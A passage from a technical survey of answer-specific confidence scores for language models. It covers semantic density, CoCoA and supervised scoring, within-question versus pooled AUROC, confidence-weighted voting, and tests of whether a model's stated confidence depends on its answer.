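Lin, Zhou and colleagues prefer a different remedy, which leaves the samples as they are and brings in the graded answer's own probability. They first turn the entropy *H* of the samples into a kind of typical probability, *P* = *e*^(−*H*). For an entropy of 0, *P* is 1, and for five equally common answers it is 0.2. With *Q* as the probability of the graded answer, the label-confidence-aware score is

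$$P \ln \frac{P}{Q}$$

This is one term of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The full divergence sums such terms over all outcomes and can't be negative, but a single term can be. In the paper's opening figure, a low value marks an answer as likely right and a high value as likely wrong, so the score should rise with uncertainty, and four invented cases show when it does.

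| Samples | *P* | *Q* | *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) | Reversed: *Q* ln(*Q*/*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| All agree | 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.15 |
| Five equally common answers | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Five equally common answers | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.28 | −0.07 |

For answers to the same question, *P* is fixed, so a less probable answer always gets a higher uncertainty, as it should. The score therefore ranks these answers exactly as their own probabilities do, and the samples do not affect the order.

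The score can rank answers to different questions in the wrong order. It assigns a higher uncertainty to the first case, where the samples are unanimous and the graded answer has a probability of 0.90, than to the third, where the model is guessing among five answers. Because the score measures how improbable the graded answer is relative to the samples, a consistent guess can appear less uncertain than a confident answer.

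The order of the two probabilities also matters. When they are reversed, the score usually rises as the graded answer becomes more probable, whereas an uncertainty score should fall. Lin, Zhou and colleagues tested both orders and found an average AUROC of 0.759 for the original and 0.645 for the reverse. The second figure is surprisingly high for a score that usually moves in the wrong direction, and they don't explain whether they changed its sign in the evaluation. Anyone implementing the method should first check the score's direction on labelled answers.

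Taking the graded answer's probability into account reportedly raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.671 to 0.769 over 22 combinations of model and dataset. The score improved in 21 of the 22. The average for length-normalised entropy over strings rose from 0.657 to 0.787, so this cruder measure ended up scoring higher than semantic entropy.

However, the comparison doesn't include G-NLL, which uses only the greedy answer's probability, so the improvement may come mostly from *Q*. The other results suggest that the formula itself contributes modestly. With the graded answer already among the samples, applying the score raised the average AUROC only from 0.773 to 0.789. Adding that answer requires comparing only one more answer with the existing clusters, which takes little computation compared with generating the samples, although Lin, Zhou and colleagues object that the extra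 computation is significant.

### CoCoA

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, also combine an answer's own probability with information from samples, but they measure whether the samples agree with that answer rather than how much they vary. Their score is a product:

$$U(s \mid x) = u(s \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(s, s_i)\big)$$

The first factor, *u*, can be −ln *p*(*s* | *x*), its length-normalised version or the average entropy of the token predictions. The second factor is the average dissimilarity between the answer and *M* samples, based on a separate language model's ratings of the answer's similarity to each sample from 0 to 1. Both factors can change with the answer, so their product measures answer-specific confidence, with higher values meaning lower confidence.

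In the Australian example, suppose the similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | −ln *p* | Average dissimilarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| It's Canberra | 1.61 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Sydney | 1.27 | 0.7 | 0.89 |
| Melbourne | 2.66 | 0.9 | 2.39 |

The probability alone ranks "Sydney" above "It's Canberra", and the product reverses this order. The product still gives the two wordings of Canberra different scores, although they are equally correct. Semantic density gives them the same score in this example, but it discards any information that the probability of the particular wording may contain.

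Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues derive the CoCoA score from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which treats each of the model's possible outputs as potentially correct and picks the candidate with the lowest expected loss against them. With zero-one loss, the expected loss is 1 − *p*(*s* | *x*), as in the derivation of G-NLL. If the loss is instead 1 minus the similarity of two outputs, the expected loss is the average dissimilarity. CoCoA multiplies this average by *u*. Decision theory does not require this product, so the case for it rests on the experiments.

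The models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. The prediction-rejection ratios below are averages over the three models for greedy answers and cover rejection of up to half the outputs. CoCoA uses −ln *p* as its first factor.

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.406 | 0.339 | 0.068 |
| Sequence probability | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.272 |
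| Dissimilarity alone | 0.467 | 0.410 | 0.100 |
| CoCoA | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.322 |
| CoCoA Light | 0.481 | 0.499 | 0.303 |

The product does better than either factor alone on all three kinds of task. The gain is largest in translation and modest in question answering, where dissimilarity alone is nearly as good. Dissimilarity alone does better on some datasets, such as TriviaQA with Llama, where its ratio was 0.614 and CoCoA's was 0.597. Adding the two factors generally worked less well than multiplying them.

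One variation isolates the effect of making the agreement term answer-specific. It replaced the average dissimilarity between the graded answer and the samples with the average over all pairs of answers, which describes the question. For Llama, this lowered the ratio by 0.008 to 0.022 on six of seven datasets. The small effect makes sense because greedy answers usually have a meaning that is common among the samples, so the two averages seldom differ much. The test can't measure how much an answer-specific term helps with unusual answers.

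CoCoA Light needs only the greedy answer, with no further sampling, when the system is in use. The researchers sampled answers to a separate set of prompts, computed the dissimilarity for each greedy answer and trained a small neural network to predict it from the model's hidden activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The ratio is only about 0.01 to 0.02 lower than with sampling. But the network learned only from greedy answers, so its accuracy on less probable answers is an open question.

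### Learning the score from graded answers

Semantic density and CoCoA assume a fixed relation between agreement and correctness. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, learn the relation from examples instead. They define the task as finding a function *g* that predicts an answer's grade from the question and the answer:

$$g(x, s) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\text{grade}(s, s_{\text{true}}) \mid x, s\big]$$

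The function *g* doesn't take the true answer as an input. If the grade is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, a perfect *g* would output the probability that the answer *s* is correct, as a perfect P(True) would.

One method trains a random forest on answers graded by word overlap. The grey-box version uses 20 features, such as the average and extreme token probabilities and entropies in the question and the answer. The white-box version adds hidden activations from the middle layer of the model that wrote the answer. The black-box version feeds the question and answer to a different, open model and uses that model's activations and probabilities, so it works even when only the first model's text is available.

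The following AUROCs are averages over Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The first column shows results for the best unsupervised score for each model, which favours the unsupervised methods.

| Task | Best unsupervised score | Grey-box | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.829 | 0.846 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| CoQA | 0.681 | 0.714 | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| Translation from French | 0.751 | 0.759 | 0.793 | 0.785 |

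Hidden activations add more than the labels do on their own. They also seem to contain information about the answer that the question lacks. Features of the question alone predicted correctness less well, and adding the question's activations to the answer's made little difference.

The white-box version loses much of its advantage over unsupervised scores when it is trained on one dataset and tested on another. Liu and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on CoQA. For Gemma 7B, the AUROC was 0.730, compared with 0.762 after training on CoQA itself and 0.725 for the best unsupervised score. Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern. The lead over the best unsupervised score stayed large only for Llama 2 7B, at 0.764 against 0.603. A user with no graded answers from the intended task may therefore gain little from this method.

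Because *g* takes the answer as an input, it can score alternatives to the greedy answer. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with TriviaQA questions that Llama 2 7B got wrong. They scored the greedy answer, the correct answer from the dataset and some less probable answers from the model. In these examples, a higher white-box score means more confidence.

| Question | Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
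| Who had a 1970s number one with "Billy, Don't Be a Hero"? | Paper Lace (greedy) | no | 0.83 |
| | Bo Donaldson & The Heywoods | yes | 0.31 |
| Which musical featured "The Company Way"? | The Pajama Game (greedy) | no | 0.14 |
| | How to Succeed in Business Without Really Trying | yes | 0.33 |
| | How to Succeed In Business Without Really Trying | yes | 0.22 |
| Who played Sandy Richardson in "Crossroads"? | Noel Clarke (greedy) | no | 0.09 |
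| | Roger Tonge | yes | 0.09 |

For the musical, the score is higher for the correct title than for the model's own answer, so a system that scored several candidates could have corrected the mistake. For the actor, both names get the same low score, which is reasonable if the model has no information about the answer. For the song, the score is much higher for the wrong band, Paper Lace. Paper Lace did release a version of the song, but the dataset's reference answer is Bo Donaldson, whose version was the American number one.

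The two correct titles differ only in one capital letter but score 0.33 and 0.22. The random forest never compares an answer with its paraphrases, so equivalent answers can get different scores. The researchers also trained it on one generated answer per question, so it had little chance to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. They chose these questions to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and don't report how common each kind is.

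### What each score requires

| Score | Needed when scoring an answer | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | Token probabilities, four to ten distinct references, an entailment model | None |
| Entropy with the graded answer added | Several samples, a way to cluster them | None |
| Label-confidence-aware score | As above, plus the graded answer's probability | None |
| CoCoA | The answer's token probabilities, several samples, a similarity model | None |
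| CoCoA Light | Token probabilities and hidden activations of one answer | Prompts without correct answers |
| Supervised score, white-box | Token probabilities and hidden activations of one answer | Graded answers |
| Supervised score, black-box | The text of one answer, an open model to process it | Graded answers |

Generating references takes most of the computation in the methods that need them. The entailment model used in semantic density has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models it was used with. The same references can be used for every answer to a question, so scoring more answers takes little extra computation. For the supervised score, most of the work is in collecting grades, and after that it takes the least computation to use. It makes sense for a system that will answer many questions of one familiar type. If the mix of questions is unfamiliar and token probabilities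 are available, semantic density or CoCoA is the safer choice.

### Confident, repeated errors

None of the scores built on agreement can detect the Turkish error, where the model names Istanbul as the capital every time. Semantic density is 1 because every reference supports the answer. Adding another "Istanbul" to the samples leaves the entropy at 0. CoCoA multiplies by a dissimilarity of 0, so its uncertainty is 0 whatever the token probabilities are. If "Istanbul" has a probability close to 1, the label-confidence-aware score is also close to 0.

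In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) use the term "consistency hypothesis" for the assumption that agreement among a model's answers indicates how far to trust them. This assumption fails for the Turkish question. Beam search might find "Ankara" as a second reference, but if the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the density of "Istanbul" hardly changes.

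A supervised score can in principle do better, because its training includes confident answers that graders marked wrong. If the model's hidden activations differ between answers it knows and misconceptions it has learned, the random forest can use the difference. The Paper Lace example shows that this doesn't always work. In a similar case from Gemma 7B, the wrong greedy answer scored 0.86 and the correct answer scored 0.15.

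Another method is to compare answers across models. *Uncovering Confident Failures* adds a term for disagreement between several language models of similar size. The term is the gap between how similar answers are across models and how similar they are within one model. If one model always answers "Istanbul" and the others answer "Ankara", the term is large even though each model's answers are consistent. This method requires running every model on every question, and it can't detect a misconception that all the models learned from similar training text.

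## Testing confidence between answers to the same question

Semantic density, CoCoA and the supervised scores can give different values to two answers to the same question. The usual test grades only one answer per question, so it can't show whether the better answer gets the higher confidence. Some tests, including the main test of semantic density, grade several answers per question and pool them in one AUROC. This adds comparisons between answers to the same question, but pairs from different questions usually far outnumber them.

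### Splitting the pooled AUROC

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. Only one answer to the second question is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC over the twenty answers is 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, because a score that is the same for every answer can't rank them.

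The ten correct and ten incorrect answers make 100 pairs:

| Correct answer from | Incorrect answer from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | First question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Second question | Second question | 9 | 4.5 |
| First question | Second question | 81 | 81 |
| Second question | First question | 1 | 0 |

The 18 pairs within questions are all ties, so they contribute 9 points. The 82 pairs between questions contribute 81 points, an AUROC of 0.988 for those pairs alone. The total is 90 points out of 100.

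The same count works for any set of graded answers. If question *x* has *P*ₓ correct answers and *N*ₓ incorrect ones, it supplies *P*ₓ*N*ₓ pairs within the question. The share *w* of all pairs that come from the same question is

$$w = \frac{\sum_x P_x N_x}{\left(\sum_x P_x\right)\left(\sum_x N_x\right)}$$

The pooled AUROC is the average credit per pair, so it is a weighted average of the two parts:

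$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

In the example, this is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, or 0.90.

The weight *w* shrinks as the test set grows. Suppose each of *n* questions has the same number of answers, a share *a*ₓ of them is correct, and the average share is *ā*. Then

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{mean}\left[a_x(1-a_x)\right]}{\bar a(1-\bar a)} \le \frac{1}{n}$$

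With 1,000 questions, the share of pairs that come from the same question, *w*, is at most 0.1%, however many answers the experimenter grades for each question. If every tie within a question became a correct ranking and nothing else changed, the pooled AUROC would rise by at most 0.0005. With one answer per question, *w* is 0.

In Zhou and colleagues' data, pairs from different questions made up 99.05% of the total on average. Their best-performing score had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, which obscures the weaker result on same-question pairs.

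A score can do well in a pooled test without using the answer. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. They rated each attempt only by how often the same model failed at the same task. On 80,036 attempts at programming tasks, this rating had an AUROC of 0.945 when all tasks were pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

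In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) found much the same for mathematical reasoning. Rating each of 192,315 solutions by whether the model's other solutions to the same problem were correct gave an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also reconstructed a published test of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden activations. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 when all problems were pooled but 0.496 among solutions to the same problem, so it had apparently learned to recognise hard problems.

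Bulut points out a problem with a baseline that scores each answer by the share of the other answers that are correct. If nine of ten answers are correct, each correct answer has eight correct ones among the other nine, while the incorrect answer has nine. The incorrect answer therefore gets the highest score, and the AUROC within the question is 0 by construction. Giving every answer the question's overall average avoids this and produces the proper baseline AUROC of 0.5.

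### Within-question discrimination

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, proposed measuring the within-question part separately. For each question, let *R*ₓ⁺ be the set of correct answers and *R*ₓ⁻ the set of incorrect ones. The within-question discrimination, or WQD, of a confidence score *C* is

$$\mathrm{WQD}(C) = \frac{\sum_x \sum_{s \in R_x^+} \sum_{s' \in R_x^-} \left[\,C(x,s) > C(x,s')\,\right]}{\sum_x |R_x^+|\,|R_x^-|}$$

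The square brackets equal 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. WQD is the share of correct-incorrect pairs from the same question in which the correct answer gets higher confidence. The ten answers about the capital of Australia, six of them correct, make 24 correct-incorrect pairs. Scoring each answer by the share of samples with the same meaning ranks all 24 pairs correctly, while semantic entropy gives both answers in every pair the same score.

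A confidence score can be well calibrated and still have poor within-question discrimination. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

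### Confidence-weighted voting

Systems often do have to choose between answers. In self-consistency, a common method for reasoning tasks, the model works through a question several times and the system returns the most frequent final answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave each answer a vote that depends on its confidence *c*ᵢ:

$$v_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* here affects only how the votes are weighted, not how the model samples. Suppose three sampled answers are "Sydney", with a confidence of 0.5 each, and two are "Canberra", with 0.9 each. Sydney wins a plain vote by three to two. At *T* = 1, Sydney still wins, with 50.1% of the total weight, but at *T* = 0.1, Canberra has 97%. A question-level score gives every answer the same weight at any temperature, so it can't change the result of the plain vote.

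Giving correct answers more weight in a vote could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If a model picks the right one of two possible answers 60% of the time, an unweighted vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If each correct answer counted double, fewer than ten samples would be enough.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, using roughly 17,000 questions from four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and Big-Bench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). Each model produced 30 reasoned answers per question, and the researchers drew from these to simulate votes of different sizes. They tuned *T* for each model and confidence score on a tenth of the data.

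The researchers compared four confidence scores. The first was the length-normalised probability of the whole response. The second and third were the model's ratings of its own answer, one on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other as either 0 or 1. The fourth was the probability that the model gave to the rating "1", which is a version of P(True). The calibration errors below were measured after recalibration with a single temperature.

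| Confidence score | Calibration error | WQD | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last column compares the ten answers used in a weighted vote with the number a plain vote needs for the same accuracy. A plain vote needed 18.6 answers on average to match weighting by P(True), so weighting used 46% fewer answers. The binary rating had by far the lowest calibration error but was the least useful for voting.

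The binary rating and P(True) came from the same prompt, so they differ only because of rounding. A model that gives "1" a probability of 0.99 for one answer and 0.80 for another will usually rate both as 1. If nearly all answers get the same rating, recalibration only has to map that rating to the average accuracy, which would explain the very low calibration error.

WQD ranked the four scores in the same order as the savings did. This would happen by chance once in 24 times, so the agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence that WQD predicts savings in general. The savings may be underestimated, since the researchers counted 31 samples whenever a plain vote of 30 couldn't match the weighted one. The gain in accuracy was much smaller, with P(True) weighting raising accuracy by 1.1% relative to plain voting for votes of ten answers.

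A WQD of 62.3% is too low for confidence to replace the vote. Returning the answer with the highest P(True) out of ten was about as accurate as a plain vote among 5.4 answers. Using P(True) only to break ties in a plain vote saved 28% of the samples, more than half of the 46% that full weighting saved.

A score can discriminate perfectly within a question and still not improve the vote. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, one sample gives the correct answer with a score of 2, and four samples give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each. The score ranks the correct answer higher in all four pairs, but if each sample's vote is weighted by its score, the wrong answer wins 4 to 2.

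The scale of the scores also affects weighted voting. With stated confidence from 0 to 100 and *T* = 1, a ten-point lead gives an answer's vote about 22,000 times as much weight, so the most confident answer decides the result. With these settings, weighted voting with ten answers was less accurate than plain voting.

P(True) did better than chance for every model on every dataset, but its WQD ranged from 53.5% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on Big-Bench-Hard to 81.4% for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K. The 123-billion-parameter Mistral model reached only 66.1% on GSM8K. One model's result therefore doesn't reliably predict another's, even within the same family.

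### Comparing answers and comparing questions

Zhou and colleagues measured discrimination within and between questions on the same responses. For the within-question part, they computed an AUROC for each question and averaged them. For the other part, they defined a cross-question index, which compares the average score *S̄*ₓ of each question with the share *a*ₓ of its answers that are correct:

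$$\Pr(\bar S_x > \bar S_{x'} \mid a_x > a_{x'}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\bar S_x = \bar S_{x'} \mid a_x > a_{x'})$$

The index is the probability that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average score. It is 1 in their two-question example. It compares the score with expected accuracy and doesn't need a cut-off between known and unknown questions, unlike the AUROC that Kadavath and colleagues reported for P(IK).

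The five models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Gemma 4. Each produced 512 responses to every question in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. The two AIME benchmarks have 30 competition mathematics problems each, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

The researchers tested four measures of certainty, each computed from the 20 most probable tokens at every step and averaged over the response. The logit gap is the difference in log-probability between the most probable token and the twentieth. Self-certainty is the average log-probability of the 20 tokens with its sign reversed, which is high when most of them are very improbable. The other two were negative entropy and the log-probability of the top token. The logit gap gave these results:

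| Model | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.732 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The cross-question index was higher than the within-question AUROC for all 20 combinations of model and certainty measure. Self-certainty did about as well as the logit gap. Negative entropy averaged 0.664 across questions but only 0.532 within them. For Qwen3-8B, negative entropy had a cross-question index of 0.647 but a within-question AUROC of 0.499, so it did not help choose an answer.

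The cross-question index has two advantages in this comparison. It uses an average over hundreds of responses, which removes much of the noise in single scores. It also includes questions that the model always or never answers correctly, which are easier to tell apart than questions of middling difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues restricted the index to questions with both correct and incorrect answers, its average for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its remaining lead over the within-question AUROC was no longer statistically significant. For Gemma 4-26B, the within-question figure was higher, at 0.568 compared with 0.498 across questions, although the uncertainty was large.

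Other scores do better within questions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.74 for stated confidence with question difficulty held constant, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models. The paper's own method, which uses records of earlier attempts, reached 0.79. Weak discrimination within questions is therefore specific to certain scores and models.

### Early and late parts of a response

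Zhou and colleagues also computed the logit gap over only part of each response.

| Tokens scored | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question index |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| All | 0.615 | 0.740 |

Certainty over the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions almost as well as certainty over the whole response, but it did no better than chance at ranking answers to the same question. This makes sense if the model's early certainty mostly depends on how hard the question is. Information about which answer is right appeared mainly near the end of the response. The within-question AUROC for the last 1,000 tokens was 0.628 with the final answer removed, so the final answer alone didn't explain this result. Gemma 4-26B was an exception, with a lower AUROC for the last 1,000 tokens (0.533) than for the whole response (0.568).

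In a different kind of model, early reasoning did help to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic puzzles, using only responses that hadn't yet stated an answer. When one of two responses to the same question was correct and the other wasn't, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. The test used 73 pairs, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points.

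Zhou and colleagues used their findings to build a voting method. It samples responses until 32 have a logit gap above a fixed threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has 256 responses. Questions on which the model seems less certain therefore get more samples. The method then ranks the responses from smallest to largest logit gap over their last 500 tokens and gives each response as many votes as its rank, so the least certain response gets one vote.

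| Sampling | Voting | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 responses | Plain | 78.71% | 100% |
| 256 responses | Weighted | 79.71% | 100% |
| 32 responses | Plain | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| 32 above the threshold | Plain | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| 32 above the threshold | Weighted | 79.54% | 17.6% |

The full method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a plain vote among 256 responses, and used only 17.6% as many tokens. The accuracy gain came from weighting the votes, which added 1.1 percentage points on the same responses. Most of the reduction in tokens came from drawing fewer responses. A plain vote among a fixed 32 responses used even fewer tokens and was only 0.17 points less accurate than a plain vote with the threshold. The early certainty signal therefore seems to contribute little, though measuring its contribution properly would require testing a weighted vote among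 a fixed 32 responses.

The benefit of weighting also depended on the model. With the threshold, weighting added 2.6 points for Gemma 4-E4B and nothing for Gemma 4-26B. Choosing the single response with the highest self-certainty out of 256 gave 73.85%, well below plain voting. This agrees with what Taubenfeld and colleagues found for P(True).

### Ties and weights

The published measures differ in details that can change a result.

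| Measure | Ties in score | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | Half credit | Every correct-incorrect pair counts equally |
| WQD | No credit, as defined | Every pair from the same question counts equally |
| Zhou and colleagues' within-question AUROC | Half credit | Every question with both kinds of answer counts equally |
| Cross-question index | Half credit | Every pair of questions with different accuracy counts equally |

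As written, the WQD formula gives 0 rather than 0.5 to a score that is constant within each question. Taubenfeld and colleagues nevertheless treat 50% as chance level, which suggests that they handled ties differently. This matters most for the binary rating, which must produce many ties. If ties earn half credit, its 52.2% means that pairs in which only the correct answer was rated 1 were just 4.4 percentage points more common than pairs in which only the incorrect answer was. Half credit is the better rule because it gives uninformative scores the same value whether or not they have ties.

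Weighting questions by their number of pairs gives more influence to those the model gets right about half the time. With ten answers per question, a question with five correct answers has 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, while a question with nine correct answers has 9. If the AUROC is 0.6 on the first question and 0.9 on the second, the average weighted by pairs is 0.68, while the equally weighted average is 0.75.

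For Gemma 4-26B, the within-question AUROC of the logit gap was 0.568 with equal weights and 0.498 with pair weights, so whether the score appears informative depends on the weights. Pair weights fit the decomposition of the pooled AUROC, and *LPDS* (2026), a study of variations on the same problem, also uses them. Equal weights better describe performance on a typical question, but they give a question with a single wrong answer as much influence as one with hundreds.

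*When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), which is about people's exercise movements, has a useful way to separate these effects. It recomputes the pooled AUROC on only the cases that qualify for the within-person test, then computes the within-person value with both kinds of weights. Any remaining difference between the pooled value and the pair-weighted within-person value must come from comparisons between people.

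### Objections to within-question tests

A question whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong has no pairs and drops out. If the model is correct with probability *q* and the experimenter grades *r* independent answers, the chance that a question stays in is

$$1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$$

With *q* = 0.95, the chance of sampling both right and wrong answers is 19% for four answers and 79% for thirty. More samples help, but even with 512 responses each, a third of the model-question pairs dropped out of Zhou and colleagues' test. Kirin's within-question result was inconclusive on GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time.

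Losing these questions does no harm when choosing among the sampled answers, because any choice would give the same result, but it does matter for general claims about reliability. The Turkish question, to which the model always answers "Istanbul", is excluded from the test, so a score could have a perfect WQD and still give full confidence to every repeated error. An evaluator should therefore report how many questions dropped out and also test the score across questions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend publishing the within-task AUROC and the share *w* alongside the pooled value.

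Within-question tests also need many labels. Taubenfeld and colleagues generated about 500,000 responses per model, and Zhou and colleagues 660,480 in total. Labeling this many responses is manageable when a program can compare a final number or letter with the correct one, and identical final answers to the same question need only one label. Researchers can also reuse existing data, as Bulut did with a public collection of 256 solutions to each of 128 problems, although only 22 problems had enough variation for the within-problem test. Long free-form answers are still expensive to grade. A researcher with only one label per question can at least compare the confidence score with a baseline that uses only the question, as Bulut suggests, to check whether looking at the answer adds anything.

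A more basic objection is that someone who sees only one answer doesn't have to choose between several, so they may need only the cross-question signal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with a probe trained on reasoning models' hidden activations just before the final answer. On four sets of factual questions, the probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. But its within-question AUROC was only about 0.65, no better than that of answer frequency, and picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as majority voting.

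Xi and colleagues then trained a model to state the probe's score as its confidence. On new datasets, this cut the calibration error of Qwen3-14B from 0.542 to 0.113. The error fell further, to 0.099, when every answer to a question was labelled with that question's average probe score, so training on a question-level signal gave better calibration on new datasets than training on answer-specific scores.

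The cross-question signal is also enough to decide how to allocate computation across tasks. In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent with a fixed token budget solved 162 tasks when it favoured those it was likely to solve using few tokens, compared with 53 when it took tasks in turn. Stopping unpromising attempts early requires a within-task signal. On another model's attempts, early stopping became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, while the monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55 early in an attempt.

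But the objection holds fully only if the question determines the answer, as it does with greedy decoding. When the system samples the answer it shows, an answer-specific score can improve decisions even though the user never sees the alternative. The score did this in the earlier example with questions A and B, although almost none of the pairs in that large test set came from the same question.

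## Whether stated confidence depends on the answer

The confidence a model states after an answer may not depend on that answer, even though the prompt usually asks how likely that answer is to be correct. A chatbot asked for the capital of Australia might reply "Canberra, 90% sure", but it might have written 90% after "Sydney" too, because the question looks easy or because it writes 90% after almost everything. The number would then be a question-level score at best, and a user couldn't tell from it that the model had sampled the wrong city.

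### Substituting the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested whether stated confidence depends on the answer by keeping the question fixed and changing the answer. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled up to 30 answers from the model and removed duplicates. For two multiple-choice datasets, MMLU (academic subjects) and LogiQA (logical reasoning), they used the four listed options. After each answer, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each confidence level it could state next, such as the digits 0 to 9.

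They compared the results for two answers with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions *P* and *Q* lie from their average *M*:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_k P_k\ln\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a model states "high" with probability 0.9 and "low" with probability 0.1 after the answer "Canberra". The divergence is 0.01 if the probabilities after "Sydney" are 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.37 if they are 0.1 and 0.9.

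For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the divergences clustered near 0 on all three datasets, with a long tail of larger values. A low divergence can be appropriate, since two wrong answers may deserve the same low confidence. But Seo and colleagues also found little change when they compared only correct answers with incorrect ones.

Counting a divergence of up to 0.1 as near zero is rather lenient. If the probability of "high" falls from 0.90 to 0.52, the divergence is only 0.09, though a user would care about the change. The measure can also exaggerate differences, because it ignores the order of the confidence levels. A model that always stated a confidence of 8 after one answer and 9 after another would have the maximum divergence.

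Two further analyses examined the models' internals. Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each earlier token contributes to a later one. By this measure, the answer contributed clearly less to the stated confidence than the question did. Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each input token affects the output, gave the answer less weight than incidental parts of the prompt, such as the word "user". This second analysis used individual examples, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

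In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a Google DeepMind study, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that the answer played a much larger role in Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence. When they replaced the internal representation of the answer's tokens in high-confidence cases with an average from 100 other cases, stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Further interventions suggested that the model evaluates the answer while writing it, stores the result at the line break that follows, and retrieves it when prompted for its confidence. Changing the activations just before the answer had no effect, which is evidence against a purely question-level signal.

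The two studies used different models and tested different things. Kumaran and colleagues removed the content of the answer, while Seo and colleagues replaced one plausible answer with another. A model could need a sensible answer before it states high confidence and still state almost the same confidence for "Canberra" and "Sydney."

### Training on pairs of answers

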